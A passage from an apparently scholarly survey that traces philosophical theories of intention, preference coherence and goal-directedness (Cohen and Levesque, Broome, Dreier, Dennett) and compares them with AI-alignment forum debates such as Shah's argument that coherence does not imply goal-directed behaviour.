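Other researchers tried to state the theory in logic. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque set out to define intention in terms of simpler attitudes and to derive the roles Bratman gave it, such as ruling out conflicting intentions and leading the agent to try again after a failed attempt.

They took belief and choice as given. An agent's beliefs leave open many possible courses of events, and the agent selects some of these. It has chosen whatever is true in all the ones it selects. Cohen and Levesque's central definition is that of a persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, agent x has the persistent goal p under this condition:

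(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (CHOOSE x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(CHOOSE x (LATER p)))

BEL stands for belief, LATER p means that p is false now but will become true, and □¬p means that p will never be true. So the agent has chosen that p will become true, believes that p is not true yet, and will keep this choice at least until it believes that p is true or never will be. Cohen and Levesque also allowed a goal to depend on other beliefs and intentions, so that an agent can drop a means after giving up the end.

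An intention to perform an action a is then a special kind of persistent goal:

(INTEND₁ x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a))

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent that intends to do an action a is committed to having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. Their definition of intending an outcome has a similar clause about belief, which excludes success by accident. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him becomes so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man has not carried out his intention, because he did not believe that this action would kill his uncle.

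The persistence condition also helps separate what an agent intends from the side effects it expects. Bratman's strategic bomber expects his attack to kill the children, and he chooses only among futures he considers possible, so the children die in every future he selects. If he learns that they have moved to another building, he no longer selects those futures, although he believes neither that the children are dead nor that they will never die in an attack. Their deaths were therefore not a persistent goal.

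But this works only if the bomber changes his mind about the side effect. If he expects the children's deaths until they happen, he never drops his attitude toward them, and that attitude satisfies every clause of the definition. Bratman avoided this difficulty by asking what the bomber would do if the children moved. Creel and colleagues concede that the theory handles side effects "for the wrong reasons" and does not solve the problem completely.

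### Singh's objections

Singh's *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991) rejected Cohen and Levesque's account of commitment for agents with limited resources. In 1992 Singh added three logical objections, which Creel and colleagues later tried to answer.

One objection to Cohen and Levesque's theory was that it allowed wishes to come true without any action. The theory assumed that nobody keeps a goal forever. Suppose someone has the persistent goal that it will snow in July, never comes to believe that it won't, and is always right when he believes it is snowing. He must eventually drop the goal, but he may do so only once he believes that it is snowing. So it will snow, even if he does nothing. Creel and colleagues brought action back into the theory, but they did so by stipulating that agents act. They assumed that an agent does not put off its goals forever and that, unless it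 comes to think a goal impossible, it eventually forms a plan that it believes it is carrying out.

Singh also pointed out that an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because to intend an action it must believe that it has not just done it. Creel and colleagues replied that an agent intends an action for the sake of a result, and that the result differs each time. A lumberjack means his second stroke to cut deeper than his first, and someone who rings an alarm again means to warn whoever is now within earshot. They concluded that agents should not intend actions for their own sake. This may be sensible for designing a robot, but it doesn't fit Anscombe's doodler, who has no further purpose and may draw the same line twice.

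Finally, Singh objected that an agent working on two plans would have to know in advance exactly how it would alternate between their steps. Creel and colleagues replied by distinguishing a strong intention, which includes a complete plan for acting now, from a weak one, which is only a commitment to be the one who brings something about. An agent can have several weak intentions and work out the details as it goes. This distinction makes the theory more practical, but it brings back the problem of deviant causal chains for weak intentions, because the man who runs over his uncle fulfils a weak intention to kill him.

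Creel and colleagues also acknowledge as an unsolved problem that, in both versions, an agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Bratman and his co-authors had introduced plans because agents cannot do that much reasoning, so the logic leaves out the limitation that made intentions useful.

### Rao and Georgeff's logic and the systems

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treated belief, desire and intention (BDI) as basic attitudes, rather than defining intention in terms of choice. Cohen and Levesque had described each possible world as a single line of events, but Rao and Georgeff used a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent at each moment. They also distinguished events that the agent carries out successfully from events that it attempts but fails to bring about, so an agent can act on an intention without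 any guarantee of success. This suits Davidson's man with the carbon copies, who doubts that he is making ten of them and so could not fulfil an intention to make ten under Cohen and Levesque's definition.

Rao and Georgeff treated commitment as a strategy. A single-minded agent, for example, gives up a goal only under conditions much like those in Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff described beliefs, desires and intentions as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. They argued that these states are critical to good performance when an agent has limited resources for deliberation.

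Working programs appeared before the logic did. According to Pollock's *Planning Agents*, the first BDI architecture to be implemented was Georgeff and Amy Lansky's PRS, in 1987. It acted on plans whose details it had not yet filled in, as Bratman recommends. Researchers also applied Cohen and Levesque's theory, particularly their work on joint intentions. Nicholas Jennings drew on that work for an industrial system, and Milind Tambe used it for STEAM, a program that coordinates teams of software agents.

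### A design principle without a test for goals

AI researchers took from Bratman the design principle that an agent's commitment to partial plans should limit its further deliberation. Some of them belonged to a research project with him at Stanford, and the 1988 paper thanks Cohen, Georgeff and Lansky as fellow members. They could apply his theory of what intentions do to their practical problem without first settling what intentions are.

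The theory changed when it was applied in engineering. In a later paper on the stability of intention, Bratman distinguished explaining when it is rational for people to reconsider their intentions from designing an artificial planner. He suggested that designers might judge a machine's habits of reconsideration entirely by their results, but he defended a more restricted approach for people.

The BDI researchers were not trying to find out whether an existing system had goals. An engineer who builds an IRMA agent knows where its intentions are because she put them there. To apply Cohen and Levesque's definition to another system, such as a trained neural network, she would first have to know what it believes and chooses, which is most of what is in dispute. Commitment in Bratman's sense is also not necessary for goal-directed behavior. The least committed Tileworld agent reconsidered its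 plans at every change but still kept filling holes as they appeared and disappeared. An AI system could likewise keep steering towards a dangerous outcome without committing to any particular plan for reaching it.

Work on AI agents still draws on this research. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, credits BDI models with showing that agency requires lasting commitments, but objects that having an intention does not determine when an agent should act on it. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, takes up the question the BDI researchers left aside and proposes numerical measures of agency and intention that investigators could use after an autonomous system has caused harm.

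## Whether any behaviour can count as coherent: philosophers in the 1990s and the forum from 2018

The preference axioms constrain how an agent ranks its options, but they don't specify when two options count as the same. In the money pump, an agent pays to trade tea for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again. It breaks transitivity only if the tea it buys back is the same option as the tea it gave up. If it wants tea that has been traded three times, it has spent three cents on something it likes better. Philosophers worked out in the 1990s how distinguishing options in this way affects the axioms. From 2018, forum writers discussed many of the same issues, starting from worries about AI.

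### Maurice's holidays

The British philosopher John Broome gave the best-known example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because that choice seems cultured to him. His preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, yet he has a sensible reason for each.

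A fuller description of his options removes the cycle. Staying at home is restful if Maurice has turned down Rome, but it is also cowardly if he has turned down the mountains. If these are different outcomes, he has four to rank, and a utility function fits everything he does. For example, his utilities could be 3 for home instead of Rome, 2 for Rome, 1 for mountaineering and 0 for home instead of mountaineering.

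| Maurice's options | Their utilities | His choice |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | 3 and 2 | Home |
| Rome or mountaineering | 2 and 1 | Rome |
| Home or mountaineering | 0 and 1 | Mountaineering |

Philosophers call this fine individuation, or reindividuation. It means counting two outcomes as different because of how or when they came about. Cases that seem to call for it are easy to find, because they require only a consideration that matters in some pairings and not in others, as Filipović (2024) points out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest at a friend's house takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one to leave the better one for her host, and nobody would call that irrational.

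The same technique works for Independence. In the Allais problem described earlier, no utility function over the prizes fits the popular pair of answers, the certain $2,400 in the first choice and a 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. But a utility function can fit them if getting nothing is worse for someone who has just passed up a certain $2,400. For example, $2,400 could have a utility of 100, $2,500 a utility of 104, nothing without regret 0 and nothing with regret −100. In the first choice, the certain prize then has utility 100 and the gamble has expected utility 0.33 · 104 + 0.66 · 100 − 0.01 · 100 = 99.32. In the second, the expected utilities are 0.34 · 100 = 34 for the chance of $2,400 and 0.33 · 104 = 34.32 for the chance of $2,500, so the popular answers maximize expected utility in both choices.

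### The emptiness problem

Broome pointed out that transitivity rules out no pattern of choices if outcomes can be divided as finely as anyone likes. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Anyone can make these preferences transitive by splitting A into "A when the alternative was B", which goes at the top of the ranking, and "A when the alternative was C", which goes at the bottom. This works whatever A, B and C are.

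Filipović illustrates what this allows with an investor called Herb, who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen but likes the thought of buying it when the alternative is Renault. His preferences form a cycle, and acting on them costs him money. But "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" can count as different outcomes, just as Maurice's two ways of staying at home do, and Herb's preferences are then coherent.

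Broome used this problem against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger. An extreme Humean believes only this. A moderate Humean also believes that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as intransitive ones, or preferring the worse means when all you care about is the result. Many decision theorists are moderate Humeans, since they require only consistency and put no limits on what an agent may value. But if any choices can count as consistent, the moderate view permits as much as the extreme one.

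Broome proposed two ways out. One is to treat outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other lets people split outcomes as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless a preference would be rational. He regarded these as versions of one condition. If turning down mountaineering to stay at home really is cowardly, that makes staying at home worse, and Maurice may split that outcome in two. Herb has no comparable justification. But both versions require a judgement about which differences can justify a preference, and that judgement goes beyond consistency. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

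His condition is hard to apply. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and who would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Feeling silly might make the outcome worse, or it might only be a feeling about the alternative he rejected. If it makes the outcome worse, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen doesn't do the same, since that is also a bad feeling produced by a rejected alternative. If it doesn't, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

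### Dreier's remedy

James Dreier, a philosopher at Brown University, wanted to keep the Humean view. In *Rational preference* he agreed that fine individuation threatens to make the axioms trivial, but he thought Broome's solution was too strong. He looked instead for a restriction that doesn't limit what the agent can value.

Dreier appealed to preferences that nobody can act on. Maurice prefers staying home, when the alternative is Rome, to visiting Rome, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity, he must also prefer staying home, when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering. He can never face that last choice, because the alternative to staying home would then be mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine it by asking himself whether he would rather be at home than on a mountain if staying home were not cowardly. If he says yes, his preferences are transitive. If he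 says no, they are intransitive even when staying home instead of visiting Rome counts as a separate outcome. Dreier held that Maurice would be irrational if he had never noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care what he was turning down.

So transitivity still rules out some preferences, but behavior can't show that anyone has them. Dreier accepted this, writing that no one could reveal intransitive preferences by what she does, since the Y she turns down on Monday and the Y she takes on Tuesday are alternatives at different times and differ in other ways that may matter to her. You have to find out how she thinks about her options, and the obvious way is to ask her.

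Savage's theory already relies on preferences between options that nobody will ever face. His theorem uses "constant acts", which have the same outcome however the world turns out, and hardly any real act is like that. The objections to Dreier have mostly been about what his test would establish. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives the case of Mauricette, who has Maurice's cycle for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she chooses the mountains over home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. Nothing suggests that she would prefer any way of staying at home to skiing, so she fails the test Maurice passes, although her preferences are no less reasonable than his.

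Dreier could answer that Rome is the outcome to split in Mauricette's case. She then ranks "Rome instead of the mountains" first, the mountains second, home third and "Rome instead of home" last, and she can pass a test built on that ranking. Mamou anticipates a reply along these lines and objects that people would then have to check every preference of this kind before they could claim to be rational. Filipović objects instead that Herb passes the test too.

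Herb likes getting a Fiat instead of a Renault better than getting a Volkswagen, and he would say so if asked. Dreier's test separates people who care about what they turn down from people who don't, but it doesn't separate sensible reasons for caring from foolish ones. A Humean may accept that, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that consistency would rule out preferences like Herb's.

Mamou replies to Broome that decision theorists never promised to say which descriptions are legitimate. Savage required a description of the problem to include everything relevant to the agent. Once the description includes everything Maurice cares about, there are no outcomes left to split, and his preferences are either transitive or not. Whether the description is a good one is a question for a separate theory. Filipović objects that the rejected alternative is highly relevant to Herb, so Herb's description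 also meets Savage's requirement. Filipović adds that any theory strict enough to exclude it would bring back the judgements Broome wanted. Filipović would give up fine individuation and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains.

### The claim that Shah attacked

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah argued against the view that intelligence alone is enough to give advanced AI goals. On that view, an intelligent agent will be coherent, and a coherent agent maximizes expected utility. He did not argue against the other reason he identified for expecting advanced AI to have goals, which is that people are likely to build it that way.

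People dispute whether anyone had held this view. Omohundro had not, at least in the paper people usually cite. He defined an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so he assumed goals from the start. An earlier LessWrong post, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, is also conditional, since it addresses readers who have "a consistent direction in which you are trying to steer the future".

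It is harder to tell what Yudkowsky was claiming. Shah thought that Yudkowsky's talks and his post on coherent decisions seemed to derive goal-directedness from the theorems. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Shah's post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2018, read Yudkowsky as claiming only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah answered that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky had made it. Kosoy's reading fits the money pumps better, because they show an agent doing worse by the standard of preferences it is assumed to have. But an argument that any sufficiently intelligent system is dangerous needs the stronger claim, or some other reason to think that the system has goals.

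### A utility function for any policy

Shah's argument uses a simple construction. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, where a history is everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. For any policy, define a utility function by

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The total utility is the sum over all the steps. The policy gets 1 at every step, and no policy can get more, so it maximizes U. Shah noted that the construction was not new and linked to an earlier paper containing it.

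A hypothetical machine acts twice, pressing a left button (L) or a right button (R) each time. Its policy is to press L first, and then the button it did not press the first time. The last column of the table uses a corrected version of the function.

| Buttons pressed | Utility at step 1 | Utility at step 2 | Total | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, R | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| L, L | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
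| R, L | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R, R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy produces the first row, which has the highest total. In the third row, the machine departs from its policy at the first step but still earns utility at the second, by doing what the policy prescribes after a departure. This is harmless when every run has the same length, but otherwise the function may need correcting. Suppose that pressing L at the first step switches the machine off, while pressing R keeps it running for three more steps. L then earns 1 in total and R can earn 3, so a machine that maximized U would press R, even though the policy is to press L.

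The corrected function awards 1 only if the machine has followed its policy at every step so far. L still earns 1, and R now earns nothing however long the run lasts. When a commenter raised the difficulty, Shah agreed and explained that he had been assuming an agent that never stops, for which either version works. A small drawback of the correction is that every action is worth 0 after a departure from the policy, so the function no longer ranks the actions the policy prescribes above others from then on.

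Shah's construction involves no probabilities. He pointed out that most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about lotteries, and that in a world without chance the axioms require little beyond transitivity. He later argued that if advanced AI is dangerous, it would presumably also be dangerous in a world it could predict perfectly, and that it would be odd if transitivity alone could show that such an AI would kill everyone.

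### The twitching robot

Shah gave three examples of agents that maximize such a function without pursuing anything: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. Nobody can exploit these agents, and it isn't even clear what exploiting them would mean, since they don't seem to have any preferences.

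Shah thought such agents could still be intelligent. The robot might contain a part that predicts the world very accurately and holds the information needed to change it, while its predictions have no effect on the twitching. One could instead define a preference as what the agent would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think, but it is hard to define choosing so that it covers an AI and leaves out a thermostat or a rock.

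Shah also used the construction against the worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. A function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others might mistakenly give 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The function would be slightly wrong, but nothing terrible would follow. The worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. Those functions are a small and special class, and an agent that maximized one would already be pursuing a goal.

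Readers often took the post to claim more than it did. Shah agreed that no one would build a twitching robot, but said that this was a fact about people that the theorems don't establish. He expected an AI that maximized an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. He also didn't think the theorems were useless, since they describe how an agent with uncertain beliefs and consistent preferences should choose. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adopts his point that any history of behavior is compatible with coherence. Grace argued in 2021 that pressure towards coherence could still make AI more goal-directed.

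### How closely the two arguments match

| | Broome and Dreier | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Transitive preferences | Maximizing expected utility |
| Case | Maurice's cycle | The twitching robot |
| Finer description | Staying at home, split by what he turned down | Whole histories, including the agent's actions |
| Result | Any pattern of choices is transitive | Any policy maximizes some utility function |
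| Response | Restrict the outcomes, or look beyond choices | Argue from goals instead of coherence |

Shah's histories are at least as fine-grained as Maurice's outcomes, because a history includes the alternatives the agent could have had. Maurice seems rational yet seems to break the axiom, so his case casts doubt on the axiom. The robot never seemed to break any axiom, but its case casts doubt on the inference from obeying the axioms to having a goal, which neither Broome nor Dreier was discussing.

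More than a year after the post appeared, Shah wrote in a comment under it that he had finally read Dreier's article and that it "basically has all of the technical content of this post". He equated fine individuation with the move from preferences over snapshots of the world to preferences over histories. He also pointed to a passage in which Dreier calls it misleading to think that decision theory tells you to maximize expected utility. Dreier argues that you have a utility function to maximize only if you obey the axioms, in which case you are already maximizing it, so he advises attending to the axioms.

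Shah's verdict is fair to the technical part, which had been in print for over 20 years by then. A forum writer who knew the article would have had less reason to think that the theorems alone restrict what a machine does. The philosophers' remedies would have helped less. Broome's remedy requires judging which preferences are rational, but a machine that steers towards something absurd may be as dangerous as one that steers towards something sensible. Dreier's requires asking the agent how it sees its options, which works only if the agent has a view of them and reports it honestly.

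### Replies in 2019 and 2020

Several replies tried to say what else the coherence arguments need. In February 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published "Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept", which distinguished preferences over states of the world from preferences over trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states. Shah had made a similar distinction. The axioms place some constraint on behaviour if outcomes are states, but then they exclude an agent like Sen's guest, who cares how she got her apple. If outcomes are trajectories, any behaviour satisfies the axioms. Broome had posed the same dilemma, and the philosopher Philip Pettit had argued in 1991 for the general conclusion that decision theory is not self-sufficient, because it takes outcomes as given and needs some other account of when two of them are the same.

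One commenter suggested a compromise: an agent may care about history, but only in regular ways. For example, if it prefers an hour in state A to an hour in state B, it should not prefer two hours in B to two hours in A. Shah's function of zeros and ones doesn't generally meet this condition. Like Broome, the commenter was restricting which preferences count, but the restriction is on their form, so nobody has to decide what is worth wanting. Shah replied that this is still an assumption added to coherence.

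Another commenter thought that Shah had made the theorems look emptier than they are, since real systems must use limited resources efficiently and even a bacterium swimming in search of food can do so well or badly. Shah agreed that the theorems have content once you assume that the agent wants some resource only as a means to other things. A money pump needs the same assumption, since an agent that enjoys spending its cents has lost nothing. Filipović makes almost the same point about people, arguing that we can't use money pumps to settle how finely to describe outcomes unless we already assume that outcomes should be described at the level of exchangeable goods.

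In December 2019 Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument but thought it missed a connection. He granted that any object can be modeled as maximizing something, but argued that this is a bad model for most objects. You could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or with one that simulates the world and picks the action with the best consequences according to a function that favors whatever the robot actually does. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing more. A good chess program, however, is easier to predict by asking what would win the game than by tracing its code. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts it treats it as maximizing expected utility. The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one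 language to the other.

Shah replied that he had discussed a similar idea in the previous post of his series, and that as an argument for danger it proves too much, because many of his relatives predict their laptops best by supposing that the laptops want something. The response was that a mouse also counts as an agent under Fernandez's definition but isn't dangerous, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimizer the best model describes.

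This reply has a precedent in David Lewis's "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). Lewis argued that a person's behaviour fits many assignments of beliefs and desires, some of them perverse. An interpreter should choose among them by presuming that the person believes and wants things that are reasonable for someone who has lived that life. Fernandez also rejects some assignments that fit the behaviour, but he rejects them because they are long, not because they are unreasonable. That makes his criterion more useful for machines, which may want things that no reasonable person would.

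Kosoy's review, written for the retrospective that ended in January 2020, granted that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behavior. Kosoy concluded that the theorems' assumptions were wrong for studying goals, and called for better theorems. Kosoy found Shah's broader suggestion, that people might avoid the danger by building AI without goals, much less promising. Kosoy argued that protecting the world from other people's dangerous AI would take elaborate long-term plans, and that producing such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah offered Google Maps as an example of a planner that doesn't seek power. Kosoy answered that it plans only within a map that people have given it, whereas a system that learned its own model of the world would discover that power is useful. Broome and Dreier don't discuss these questions, because they had no reason to ask what kinds of agent would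 be worth building.

The argument from physical size was also new to the dispute. The commenter who raised the point about Shah's function also doubted that anyone could build an agent with an effectively random policy, because it would need a lookup table larger than the universe. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, there are 4ⁿ histories of n steps, and by step 133 they outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar table, a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation, and acknowledged that it could not be built. But he was asking what intelligence is, and nobody in the debate over Maurice seems to have used size to limit which preferences an agent could have.

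Shah replied that the twitching robot would still be possible, since it needs no table. So the argument rules out his third example but not the first two. It would support the inference from intelligence to goals only if every compact system that does well across many situations had to work by pursuing outcomes. In a 2026 comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky argued instead that training would remove the strange preferences over histories on which the construction depends.

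## Forum definitions of goal-directedness and their philosophical precedents

Shah's construction showed that every policy maximizes some utility function, so maximizing one can't be what separates a chess program from a twitching robot. Between 2018 and 2022, forum writers therefore made several proposals about what else a goal involves. Most of these are closer to an older debate about machines and animals than to Anscombe's or Davidson's work on human action.

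### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the current state and another one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used this idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* to define purpose for both machines and animals.

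They looked only at how an object's output relates to its input, and left its internal organization to what they called functional analysis. They defined behavior as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A gun may serve someone's purpose, but it can also fire at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own.

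The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning its distance from the goal controls its behavior. Suppose it is 10 degrees off course. If each correction removes half the error, the error falls to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings to 15 degrees on the other side, then to 22.5 degrees on the first side, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They also distinguished predictive behavior, such as a cat running to where a mouse will be, from non-predictive behavior, such as an amoeba following whatever attracts it.

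In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admitted that this was vague, but defended it by appealing to voluntary action, in which a person who picks up a glass chooses a purpose without choosing each muscle movement. However, we know this by introspection, and their method was supposed to use only what an outside observer can see.

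The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly everything in the paper. He pointed out, for example, that a motionless object would count as behaving whenever the things around it moved. According to *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy’s “General Systemology”*, he denied that the new concepts of purpose and teleology were useful or could do what their inventors claimed. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complained that he seemed to object "emphatically" to everything they had written, and rebuked him for offering no account of his own. Taylor accepted the rebuke and, in a rejoinder, explained purpose in terms of belief and desire. He used both terms very broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses counts as having believed that it would hold him. He also remarked that a person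 does not have to watch her own behavior to find out what her purpose is, and Anscombe argued something close to this a few years later.

Definitions like the one from 1943 have trouble when the object of a goal doesn't exist or is never reached. If a goal is a relation to another object, that object has to exist. But a cat can crouch at an empty mousehole to catch a mouse, to use the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example. A torpedo that runs out of fuel has a real target but never reaches it. One can reply that both would have succeeded in other circumstances, but then the definition has to specify which circumstances count.

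These definitions may also include too much. A pendulum returns to rest from wherever you push it, yet it doesn't seem to have a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts it with a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which plainly does. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, had tried to exclude cases like the pendulum by requiring that a disturbance and the response to it can vary independently. The pendulum fails this test because the force on it depends entirely on how far it has swung. Bedau instead distinguished the two by whether the result is good for the system, since the woodpecker benefits from finding grubs but the pendulum doesn't benefit from coming to rest.

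### Dennett's three stances

Dennett asked instead when it is useful to treat something as having goals. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, you predict a chess computer from its voltages and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that its parts work as intended and predict it from its program. From the intentional stance, you treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. If you leave your queen undefended, you can predict, without knowing how the computer works, that it will take the queen.

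Dennett saw that this strategy can be applied to anything. In his 1981 example, we could say that a lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we could have predicted that anyway. For Dennett, an intentional system is one whose behavior the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously", and the lectern is not one because the strategy adds nothing. The utility function that Shah later gave the twitching robot likewise fits the robot's behavior without helping us predict it.

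Dennett counted thermostats as believers, although their few beliefs concern little more than whether the room is too cold or too warm. A thermostat has so little connection to its surroundings that you could rewire it to control the speed of a car, and nothing inside it would count against interpreting its beliefs as being about speed. A system with more senses and more ways of behaving fits fewer environments, and if you move it, it detects the change and adapts. Dennett therefore thought that thermostats and people differ in degree, and that any system the intentional strategy predicts well enough has beliefs in the fullest sense.

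This seems to make beliefs depend on who is predicting. Dennett replied by imagining Martians who could predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They would know exactly how his fingers would move, but they would miss the pattern he shared with someone who placed the same order with different movements, and that pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it.

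### Block's machine

Block's imagined machine is a counterexample to tests based only on behavior. Programmers write out every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them in the machine. It finds one that starts the same way as the current conversation and prints the next line. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict its replies very well, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on what kind of processing produces it.

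Dennett answered that such tables grow too fast to matter. If there were only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of ten turns, there would be 10³⁰ sequences. Any real system that handles an open-ended conversation must therefore use internal states to work out its replies. For Dennett, these states count as representations because of the part they play in behavior that the stance already predicts. Block could accept all of this and still say that the machine, though impossible to build, shows what we mean by "intelligent". He was discussing what intelligence is, whereas Dennett was largely discussing what would be good evidence for it.

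Small tables do exist, however. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, so one program can play it perfectly by looking up each move, and another by searching ahead for moves that lead to a win. You can't tell the two programs apart by playing against them. If you enlarge the board and give both programs the new rules, the one that searches can still play, but the other has no entry for the position. A definition of goal-directed behavior can distinguish the programs by what they would do on other boards or by how they work inside, and the forum proposals each used one of these criteria.

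### Agents and devices

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation in "Agents and Devices" (2018). A device, in their terms, is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given what has happened so far. An agent is a system that learns about its environment and acts to achieve some goal. Both descriptions assign a probability to any observed path x, and Bayes' rule then gives

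P(agent | x) = P(x | agent) · P(agent) / [P(x | agent) · P(agent) + P(x | device) · P(device)]

A simplified example shows why this works. A dot on a board of 64 squares makes ten moves that take it round a wall to a particular square by the only shortest path. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have any square as its goal and takes the best move 90% of the time. This path then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰/64, or about 0.005. Suppose also that the only device considered chooses each move at random from four directions. The path then has a probability of 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million, so the agent explanation is over 5,000 times more probable if both started out equally likely. If the dot had gone round in circles, its path would have been much more probable given a simple device that keeps turning right than given an agent with any of these goals.

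Orseau and colleagues got similar results in small simulated grids. Their method classified an object moving in circles as a device and one heading straight for a zone as an agent, with other paths in between. It also gave more weight to simpler explanations. Fernandez proposed much the same method in words the following year, though his post doesn't make clear whether he knew Dennett's work. The classification depends on which devices and goals the observer starts with and how the observer measures their simplicity. Dennett's Martians, who can predict behavior from physics alone, would presumably classify everything as a device, and two observers may reasonably classify the same path differently.

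### Shah, Flint and Ngo

In "Intuitions about goal-directed behavior" (2018), part of the same series as his post on coherence, Shah suggested that a system is goal-directed if you can predict what it does in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some particular goal. He excluded "goals" such as following a particular policy or choosing actions that start with the letter A, but said he didn't know how to draw the line in theory. He also excluded systems that seem goal-directed only because they are looking at another agent. Similarly, Frankfurt had excluded the spider on strings because the boy guides its legs.

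The emphasis on new circumstances has several precedents. *Teleonomy*, a recent article on a proposed replacement for the word "teleology", reports that a common strategy in the 1940s was to begin with behavior that shows "persistence" and "plasticity". A persistent animal keeps trying when something gets in its way, and a plastic one can reach the same end by different routes. Psychologists have also studied the difference between goal-directed and habitual behavior for over 50 years. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, then the experimenter makes the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. A rat that was pressing to get the food now presses less, whereas one that was pressing out of habit carries on.

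Alex Flint's "The ground of optimization" (2020) concerned a wider class, optimizing systems. An optimizing system tends to move from any of a large set of starting points towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess, x, to reduce (x² − 2)². Starting from 1, the guess might go to 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39. If someone changes the last value to 1.1, the program moves the guess back towards 1.414 without detecting the change.

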